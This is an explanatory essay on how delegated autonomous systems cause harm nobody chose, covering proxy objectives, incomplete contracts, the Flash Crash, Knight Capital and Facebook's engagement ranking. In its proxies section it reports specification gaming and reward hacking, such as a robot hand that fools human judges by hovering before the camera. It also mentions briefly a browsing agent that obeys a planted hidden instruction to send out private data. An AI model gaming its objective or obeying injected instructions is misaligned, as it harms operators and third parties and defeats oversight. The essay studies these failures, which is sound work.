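# Harms that no one intended from delegated autonomous AI systems

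## How a harmless goal can lead to harm nobody chose

A delegated system is software that receives a goal and chooses at least some of the steps towards it. Examples include trading programs, the ranking systems behind social media feeds, and coding assistants with access to a company's servers. People use such systems because spelling out every step would take more effort than the work is worth, or because nobody knows the best steps in advance. But a system that chooses its own steps can choose one that does damage, even when the person who set the goal did not want that and the programmers made no error in the code. Computer scientists, lawyers, economists and researchers who study industrial accidents have each described how this happens, mostly under different names.

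In an invented example, a shop that sells a monthly subscription tells an AI agent to reduce cancellations. (An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and takes actions, such as sending messages or running commands, over many steps.) The agent tries several kinds of message on customers who are about to leave. Messages that make people feel guilty work best, so it sends more of them, and more often, until it is harassing some customers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar customer-retention agent to illustrate unintentional harm. The paper counts harm as unintentional if the person who deployed the agent did not seek the harmful result. How severe the harm is and who is held responsible for it are separate questions.

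### Goal, means, outcome and risk

It is hard to say whether the shop intended the harassment, because the question covers four things, each of which a person can intend or not. The goal was fewer cancellations, which the shop did intend. The means were the guilt-laden messages, which the shop left to the agent and may never have read. The outcome was that a number of customers were distressed, which nobody at the shop wanted. The risk was the chance, before anything had happened, that an agent with this goal and the freedom to choose its methods would start to pester people. The shop may have known of that risk and disregarded it, or never thought about it.

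Criminal law distinguishes several levels of intent and fault. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) collects these distinctions, mainly from English and American law, to ask how they might apply to software. A person directly intends a result when the purpose of the act is to bring it about. Direct intent also covers the means. In 1960, an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Oblique intent covers side effects that the person knows are virtually certain, as when someone bombs an aircraft for the insurance money without particularly wanting the passengers to die. Recklessness is consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence is a lower level of fault, since a negligent person may be unaware of the risk but should have noticed it.

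For delegated systems, a harm is one "that no one intended" when humans chose the goal but no human wanted the harmful outcome or picked the means that produced it. The shop can still have allowed such a harm recklessly or negligently, and whether it did may change over time. In the first week, the shop has no idea what its agent is writing. By the third week, it has forty complaints in its inbox, and if it leaves the agent running, it can no longer claim that the harm was a surprise.

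Philosophers also distinguish between harm that someone uses as a means and harm that someone merely foresees as a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, this distinction alone does not excuse the harm. A doctor may give morphine for pain while foreseeing a danger to the patient, but could not justify a lethal dose for kidney stones by saying that the death was only foreseen. The benefit must be proportionate to the harm, and on plausible versions of the doctrine the person must also look for less harmful alternatives. The same entry reports research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In any account of an incident, the teller's anger can therefore affect how they describe what the operator meant.

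Ashton points out that a tiny chance of a bad result per action can become a large chance over many actions. A shop assistant who writes twenty letters a week could ignore a one in ten thousand chance that a letter causes serious distress. At the same odds, an automated agent that sends ten thousand messages has about a 63 per cent chance of causing serious distress at least once, if the messages are independent of one another.

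### The parties, and where the boundaries run

The developer built or trained the shop's agent. The operator, here the shop, gave it a goal and access to the customer list. When the operator is one private person, "user" is a more natural word. The agent harms the customers, who are third parties because they neither built nor used it.

There is no agreed threshold for how much choice software needs before it counts as a delegated system. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. The most important for delegation is underspecification, the extent to which the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. The others are how directly it affects the world, how far it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective,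 and how much it plans over long periods. Someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine still picks every paper, while a more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no human at the controls but have little agency in this sense, because they affect only the product in front of them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition and borrows the list from Chan and colleagues.

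Two boundaries need drawing. One runs between these harms and ordinary software faults. Chocron and colleagues also count as unintentional harm the case of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's server and slows it down for everybody else. If the cause is a loop that never stops retrying, nothing in the case involves a choice of means, and an engineer can fix it by finding the wrong line. The retention agent has no wrong line. Guilt worked, and the agent did more of what worked. Chan and colleagues likewise hold agency apart from bugs. (The boundary is not perfectly clean. Someone could call the absence of a weekly limit on messages a bug, and after the complaints arrive the shop probably will.)

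The other boundary separates unintended harm from deliberate harm. If the shop had set out to frighten its customers into staying, that would be misuse. A harder case is a browsing agent that reads a hidden instruction planted on a web page by an attacker and starts sending out private data. The attacker chose this harm, so it falls outside the class of harms that nobody chose, even if it looks similar to the operator. Chocron and colleagues, however, classify it as unintentional harm because the operator meant well.

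The harms within these two boundaries still vary, and rival schemes divide them into misalignment, mistake and structural harm. The lack of intent also does not settle who is responsible for them. Some writers see a responsibility gap, in which no human can fairly be blamed for what the machine did, while Chan and colleagues insist that describing a system as having agency does not shift moral responsibility away from people.

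### Proxies, gaming and side effects

The shop presumably wanted customers who were content to stay, but it gave its agent a goal based on cancellations, which it could count. Such a goal is a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system pursues in place of everything its operator cares about.

Much of the vocabulary for what goes wrong with proxies dates from 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.) listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system they built and deployed produced harmful and unexpected results. Two of the five problems come from writing down the wrong objective, and the paper notes that these would persist even with perfect learning and infinite data. More training would not fix them because the system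 is already doing what earns the reward.

The first is the negative side effect. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase of water in its path because the direct route is faster. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and many other things, and no one can list them all. An objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment assigns no value to the rest, so the robot may do major damage elsewhere for a very small gain on the task.

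Amodei and colleagues called the second problem reward hacking. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its own camera. The broader term is now specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, humans judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to appear to grasp it by hovering between the object and the camera.

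Gaming differs from a side effect in whether the operator gets what it asked for in any useful sense. If the shop's agent made the "cancel" button hard to find, it would be gaming the goal, because cancellations would fall without customers being any happier to stay. If its messages persuaded most customers to stay but badly upset a few, the upset would be a side effect. Harassment could be either, depending on what the shop meant by "reduce cancellations", which it very likely never decided.

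Krakovna and colleagues argue that because specification gaming comes from an error in the task description, a better learning algorithm can make the result worse. A weak system may never find the loophole and may end up doing something close to what the designer wanted, while a strong one finds it. They also argue that no objective test separates gaming from ingenuity, which is what people hope for when they delegate. They put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped to beat the champion Lee Sedol.

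Most of the early examples came from researchers who wrote reward functions for simulated robots and video games, so they were easy to dismiss. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, extends the point to tasks that users set, noting that the system may find an easier route the user never expected unless the user describes the task carefully and in enough detail. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems to real deployments, one for each, to look for aspects that the technical definitions leave out.

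### Why nobody can write the full instruction

The shop could have given better instructions, but no instructions would have covered every case. Economists and lawyers have studied a version of this problem between people for decades. Ideally, someone who hires another person would sign a complete contingent contract, which fixes the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why real contracts are never complete. People fail to imagine every circumstance, and working out terms for the ones they can imagine takes time and money. Some things that matter leave no evidence that a court could check. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it once they know more. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane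 destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Each of these reasons has a counterpart in the design of AI systems, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified goals are routine and largely unavoidable. Writing better instructions is therefore of limited use as a general remedy, though it may be sound advice after any particular incident.

Yet people often hire one another on incomplete terms, usually without this kind of harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with the box-moving example. A human mover who is paid per box will walk around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. The mover knows that the contract carries implied terms, which courts, employers, reputation and embarrassment all help to enforce. The robot has only the written term. Adding the rule "never break a vase" would not be enough, because breaking it is sometimes right, such as when the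 boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need at once.

Human agents have the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from economics in which a repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics mislead customers about what needs fixing. According to the theory, when an employer can measure only part of the work, a weaker incentive on that part may produce better work overall. This is an argument for paying teachers a salary instead of a bonus for test scores. By the same reasoning, the subscription shop might do better with an agent under less pressure to cut cancellations.

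The contract argument dates from 2018 and concerns reward-driven robots. Today's language models were trained on an enormous amount of text about how people expect one another to behave, and a model asked whether a shop should harass its customers will say no. This closes some of the gap between what an agent is told and what people expect of it. But an agent that can state an implied term may not act on it for weeks on end when making customers feel guilty is such an effective way to lower the number it is trying to lower. Finding out whether it will requires experiments and records of real use, because the analogy with contracts cannot settle the question.

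### What happens when the goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine how much harm an incomplete goal can do. In the model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and the human values more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives the system a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps improving its score on the proxy, ignoring the other attributes, until it can improve no further.

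Their first theorem is that when a system settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts towards its score, so it would not yet have settled.

Whether this leaves the human worse off depends on the numbers, as a small invented example shows. Let *a* be the shop's retained revenue and *b* its customers' goodwill, with *a* + *b* at most 100 and neither below zero. The true value to the shop is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The agent's score is √*a* alone. At the start, *a* = 10 and *b* = 60, which leaves 30 units of spare resources.

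| Stage | *a* | *b* | Agent's score (√*a*) | True value (√*a* + √*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 60 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Spare resources used up | 40 | 60 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Goodwill running down | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| End | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The agent first uses the spare resources, and the shop gains as much as the agent's score does. It then starts to use up goodwill, but true value still rises slightly, reaching its maximum of 14.14 at the even split. After that, true value falls, slowly at first, and drops below its starting value only when *a* passes about 99. The agent's score rises throughout, so a manager watching it would see steady success, and a check of the true value halfway through would show no problem.

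The loss in the example is modest, 10.0 against 10.9, because goodwill cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows when losses can be much larger. Suppose that pushing the world too far in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states worth at least any given amount form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.) Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of value, however low, the system will end up at or below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary, since without it some incomplete proxies do not guarantee such losses. The theorem typically applies where there are diminishing returns, like those in the example, and rising costs.

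In the model, requiring the agent to leave goodwill at 60 would prevent the loss. It would stop at *a* = 40 with a true value of 14.07, very near the best possible. But the designer must then protect a large set of attributes without knowing what they all are. Alternatively, the human can step in regularly and revise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can give steady improvement, but only if the system does not destroy resources for nothing and does not change the world too fast for the human to react. Without the first assumption, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

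A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives the true goal by far the largest reward but also gives a small reward for an intermediate state on the way there. In its main example, an agent that reaches the goal must then spend a very long time in a state that earns little. An agent that stays in the intermediate state collects, on average, a twentieth of the goal's reward at every step, which adds up to more, so the best policy under the proxy is never to reach the goal. The shop might similarly give its agent a small bonus for each conversation with a wavering customer. Customers who decide to stay have no more such conversations, so the agent would earn more by keeping them wavering.

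### Harm from parts that each work

The harms described so far come from one system with one flawed goal, but harm can also come from several systems together, none of them seriously flawed. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, applies that account to autonomous weapons.

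In Perrow's theory, serious accidents are a normal property of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system share so many connections that operators cannot easily tell which one has failed. Tight coupling, which Perrow described as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items", lets trouble in one place spread before anyone can stop it. When both conditions hold, small faults can combine through interactions that no one had in mind. During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their picture of how the plant could behave. Backup devices do not necessarily help, since each adds new interactions and may encourage people to take greater risks.

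This can also happen in systems more ordinary than a power station. Suppose one of the shop's customers has an AI assistant that answers routine mail. The retention agent treats any reply as a sign of interest and writes again, the assistant politely answers, and the two exchange messages all night. Someone who inspected either program alone would find it doing a sensible job. UNIDIR itself compares the problem to "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms interact too fast for humans to respond.

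High reliability theorists, a rival school, dispute that such accidents are inevitable. They argue that good organisation and constant attention to small failures can make dangerous technology extremely safe, and they cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. UNIDIR doubts that this applies to machines that run largely without human observation. That doubt seems reasonable for a trading program, but less so for a retention agent whose messages a manager could read every morning.

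Neither school establishes how often these harms occur. An "inevitable" accident may happen every week or once in a century. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove what a fixed proxy does in the long run, but give no data on how often real operators leave one in place that long. Krakovna and colleagues list 60 examples but don't count the tasks that went well. The severity of the harm is equally uncertain. If the shop in the worked example instead starts at *a* = 10 and *b* = 10, the agent still drives goodwill to zero, but the shop finishes well ahead by its own measure, at 10.0 against 6.3. Only measurement can establish which of the two shops a real operator resembles.

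## Trading algorithms: what the official inquiries found

Financial markets are a good source of measurements because exchanges keep timed records of trading that regulators can demand to see. Two American cases are especially well documented. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. Most of the programs involved in the Flash Crash seem to have worked as their owners designed them, while Knight's did not. The Flash Crash is therefore the better example of systems pursuing their assigned goals in harmful ways, although a later fraud case complicates the claim that nobody meant any harm.

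### The Flash Crash, step by step

The official account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the sale makes money if the market falls. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash later in 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its main findings at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

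At 2:32 pm New York time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The company's automated program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

A rule like this normally slows selling when few people are trading. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can differ greatly from how many people want to keep them. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, making the program's target 900 for the next. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts around faster and volume reaches 40,000, the target rises to 3,600, even though no new buyer has appeared. The fund presumably wanted to sell without driving down the price, but its program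 was set to sell a share of volume, a proxy objective like the subscription shop's cancellations.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell at great speed, absorbed some of the first selling, along with investors who wanted to hold the contracts and arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is expensive. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares or index funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

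Many individual shares kept falling. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, E-minis were already rallying when Procter & Gamble reached a low of $39.37 at 2:47:15 and the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in these shares under its own rules, but orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Some came from stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a share has fallen to a set price. The private investors who had placed them had delegated the decision to sell and were not at their screens to reconsider it.

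Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60 per cent off the market price. An investor whose stop-loss order sold a share at half its value would therefore still have taken the loss.

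### What people decided and what they left to the program

People at the fund decided to hedge, chose the amount, and picked a rule based only on volume. At 2:44, when the market had almost run out of buyers, the program kept selling because its rule did not distinguish a busy market from a panicking one, and nobody at the fund had to decide to continue.

It is less clear whether the fund was careless. Nautilus calls the order large but basically unremarkable and reports that Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. The joint report found that the order produced the largest daily change in any trader's E-mini position that year. A trade can be routine for a firm and still be exceptional for the market. The fund may also have had a sensible reason to leave price out of the rule. It was selling to protect itself against falling prices, and a price limit that stopped the selling after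 a sharp fall would have stopped the hedging when the fund needed it most.

The program also had very little freedom. It could not choose what to sell or in which market, and it did not learn. It controlled only how much to sell from one minute to the next, though in a thin market this was enough to affect the outcome. It would rank low on the scale of agency that Chan and colleagues use, well below a modern AI agent.

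### Rival explanations

A sudden change in high-frequency traders' behaviour could explain why buyers disappeared. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every completed E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little at any moment, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders. They chose these accounts by their behaviour before 6 May, so the crash could not affect the selection.

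The 16 accounts traded much as usual. On the earlier days, their holdings rose and fell with the price in a regular pattern from second to second, and that pattern did not change as prices collapsed. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days. Slower intermediaries, which the paper calls Market Makers, never held more than 1,500. Together these firms could carry only a small fraction of a 75,000-contract sale. Shortly before the five-second pause, the High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further.

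A firm that always gets rid of its contracts within moments does no harm when a long-term buyer is waiting, but it becomes dangerous when there is none, even if no one has changed a setting. This is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. Kirilenko and colleagues do not say what caused what, because holdings and prices affect each other. Their agreement with the official account is not independent confirmation, because the joint report drew on an early version of their paper and all four of them had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

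Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally allow a seller in Chicago to benefit from buyers in New York. If that link breaks, the seller has to rely on buyers already in the local market, and the price must drop much further to attract them. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, reports that prices diverged across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this divergence were the first to crash. On this account, the fund was partly a victim, because a large seller in such a market can lose a great deal. The same program might have done little damage if the link had held. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right for a pattern observed in one crash.

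Accounts also differ on how the fund sold. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, its program waited for buyers to accept its offers, which makes it harder to blame for pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found instead that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. This supports the official view that the fund actively put pressure on the price, but it does not show that this pressure alone would have caused a crash.

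### The trader who meant to deceive

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC filed a complaint against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London as the only employee of his own company. The case concerned spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Many trading programs compare the number of buy and sell orders and treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price will drop. A trader can exploit this by displaying large sell orders, waiting for the price to dip, and buying.

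The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016), which settled the CFTC's case against Sarao, describes the software he hired programmers to build. It placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the current price. When the price moved, the software moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so that hardly anyone could buy from them. Sarao switched it on and off with a mouse click. His intention is not in doubt, because he had told one programmer in an email that he wanted to "spoof [the market] down".

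On 6 May 2010 he ran this software continuously from 12:17 until 2:40 pm New York time. Its orders eventually totalled 3,600 contracts and made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all the sell orders on display. When he cancelled them at 2:40, they were almost equal to all the buy orders in the market. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also placed 135 smaller sell orders totalling 32,046 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them before anyone traded against them.

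Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted making at least $12.8 million from a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, after prosecutors asked for no more prison time because he had helped them identify other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

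The court found that Sarao "contributed to" an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. It cited the regulators' preliminary finding that such an imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity (a shortage of people ready to trade), which in turn contributed to the crash. Each step allows for other causes, and the court did not specify how much Sarao contributed.

The effect of his layering was probably too small to cause the crash alone. Over the whole period covered by the case, the E-mini fell on average by slightly more than one tick, the smallest possible price move, while his layering software was running. A tick was then about 0.025 per cent of the price, and the E-mini fell by about 5 per cent in the crash, or roughly 200 ticks. He also used similar methods on 4, 5 and 10 May without causing a comparable crash. His largest orders were gone by 2:40, five minutes before trading in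 the E-mini stopped.

But 6 May was one of Sarao's most aggressive days, so the average may understate his effect, and two hours of false selling pressure could have discouraged buyers well before the fund began to sell. Sarao had traded this way on other days without causing a crash, but the fund had also made similar trades for decades without one. Several causes probably had to coincide, and there is no way to test whether the crash would have happened without Sarao or without the fund.

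As far as the evidence shows, nobody intended the Flash Crash itself, but Sarao's guilt means that not everyone involved acted innocently. He intended to mislead other traders and move the price, so his own part was misuse. The court did not find that he wanted a market-wide collapse, though, and he had reason to want the market working because he hoped to use the same tactic the next morning.

The case also resembles the one in which a browsing agent reads an attacker's hidden instruction. Sarao put misleading information where other traders' programs would read it, without breaking into anyone's software. Those programs did what their owners had built them to do. A deceptive signal can have the same result for a program's owner as an honest one.

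### Knight Capital, a fault without a choice

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces Knight's loss to 2003, when the firm stopped using a piece of code called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone activated the code after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

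In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the switch activated Power Peg. That server kept trading on customer orders after it had filled them. From 212 orders, the system produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

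Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up, but the account's $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could stop new orders. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

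Knight bore most of the cost, but third parties bore some of it. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10 per cent. Other investors who traded in those minutes got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

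Knight's router repeated a step because part of its code was missing, not because it chose a harmful means to a goal. The SEC pointed out that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Such a check would not have helped the mutual fund in 2010, because its program was doing what the fund had set it to do. Both cases unfolded quickly, and the SEC warned that automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The warning applies equally to a badly chosen rule.

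The order also shows that legal words for intent may be a poor guide to what people wanted. The SEC concluded that Knight "willfully" broke the rules, although no one there wanted what happened. According to a footnote, the word in American securities law means only that a person knows what they are doing, even if they don't know that it breaks a rule.

### What the records can establish

Regulators could reconstruct these events in more detail than any outsider could. The CFTC and SEC (2010) had less than two weeks to produce their first report on the Flash Crash, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), they gathered data on more than 19 billion traded shares, and the best prices on every exchange for over 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day. Regulators can also see which account made a trade, while the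 public sees only prices and quantities. In Knight's case, the SEC could trace the fault back through nine years of the firm's own decisions.

Kirilenko and colleagues had account-level data on every completed trade, but no data on orders that never led to one. Sarao's method depended on such orders, so a study of completed trades could describe other traders' reactions and still miss what some of them may have been reacting to.

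The legal findings have a different weakness, which is that no opposing expert challenged the regulators' account at a trial, because Sarao and Knight both settled. Sarao admitted the court's findings and promised not to dispute them in public, while Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's. The lack of a trial matters more for the claim that Sarao contributed to the crash, which depends on how thousands of other traders would have behaved without him, than for facts such as the number of servers, which anyone with the logs can count.

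Inquiries of this kind also can't show how often such harms happen, because investigators choose cases for their size. INSEAD Knowledge mentions further flash crashes in 2013 and 2019, but a rate can't be worked out from a list of memorable crashes, which leaves out the days when similar programs ran without trouble. Smaller failures may never become public. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. The SEC describes that incident in one paragraph of its order on a loss about sixty times as large.

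## Recommendation systems: what field studies and internal documents show

The harms that people attribute to social media feeds, such as growing hostility between political groups, are harder to study than a market crash because they leave no record comparable to prices, and the companies that run the feeds hold most of the data. Outsiders have had to rely on internal documents that reached the press, human rights inquiries, and experiments that change what people see. There is good evidence that ranking for engagement selected angrier political posts, at least on Twitter. The evidence on whether such ranking changes people's attitudes for long is mixed, and the measured effects are small.

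### How a feed ranks posts

A feed can show someone only a few of the available posts. To choose them, the ranking system predicts how likely that person is to like, share or comment on each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engagement is a proxy objective because it stands in for what the user values.

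The choice of weights strongly affects the ranking. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article about internal company documents, describes a point system that Facebook used to measure interaction. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30. The example below uses those points as ranking weights, with invented probabilities for two posts.

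| | Friend's holiday photo | Post insulting a party's voters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (1 point) | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction (5 points) | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of a significant comment (30 points) | 1% | 5% |
| Ranking score | 0.80 | 1.85 |
| Users who say they want more posts like it | 70% | 25% |

The insulting post ranks first by a wide margin, and 1.50 of its 1.85 points come from comments. A comment calling the post a disgrace adds as many points as one agreeing with it. The last row has no effect on the ranking. The photo would rank first if a comment were worth less than 3.75 points, so whoever sets the points per comment also determines, perhaps without realising it, how much abuse people see.

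### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed show that the company also had another motive: comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

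The changes partly worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed, the number of daily users mostly improved, and people found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were now doing best. A team of data scientists took up his complaint in a memo, writing that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content".

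The change also affected what people wrote. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. By giving people a reason to write harmful posts more often, the ranking could do more damage than if it had only selected among existing posts.

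These witnesses had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party can use an algorithm to excuse a nasty campaign. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in 2017, but the clashes could account for much of that. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true of the United States, but it doesn't explain why a Polish party would change its posts in 2018.

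Nothing in the published documents suggests that anyone at Facebook wanted angrier politics, so in early 2018 the harm was unintended in the ordinary sense. By April 2019 at the latest, staff had described it in writing, and one data scientist had proposed reducing the spread of posts reshared far beyond the original poster's friends and followers. In spring 2020, when ranking posts about civic and health matters, Facebook began giving less weight to how likely people further down a chain of reshares were to share or comment on them. Early tests showed that this change reduced the spread of false content.

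Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the fix to other kinds of posts. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". From then on, Facebook knowingly tolerated the harm. It was already using a partial remedy but would extend it only if doing so did not materially reduce MSI, the measure that had caused the trouble. The memo is Stepanov's summary of a meeting and concerns one proposal, so it does not establish that the company refused every remedy. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

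### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. By mid-2018 around 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, and the company had no staff there. The MSI change came five months after the campaign began, so it could not have contributed to the first attacks. The dispute is about how Facebook ranked and policed posts before then.

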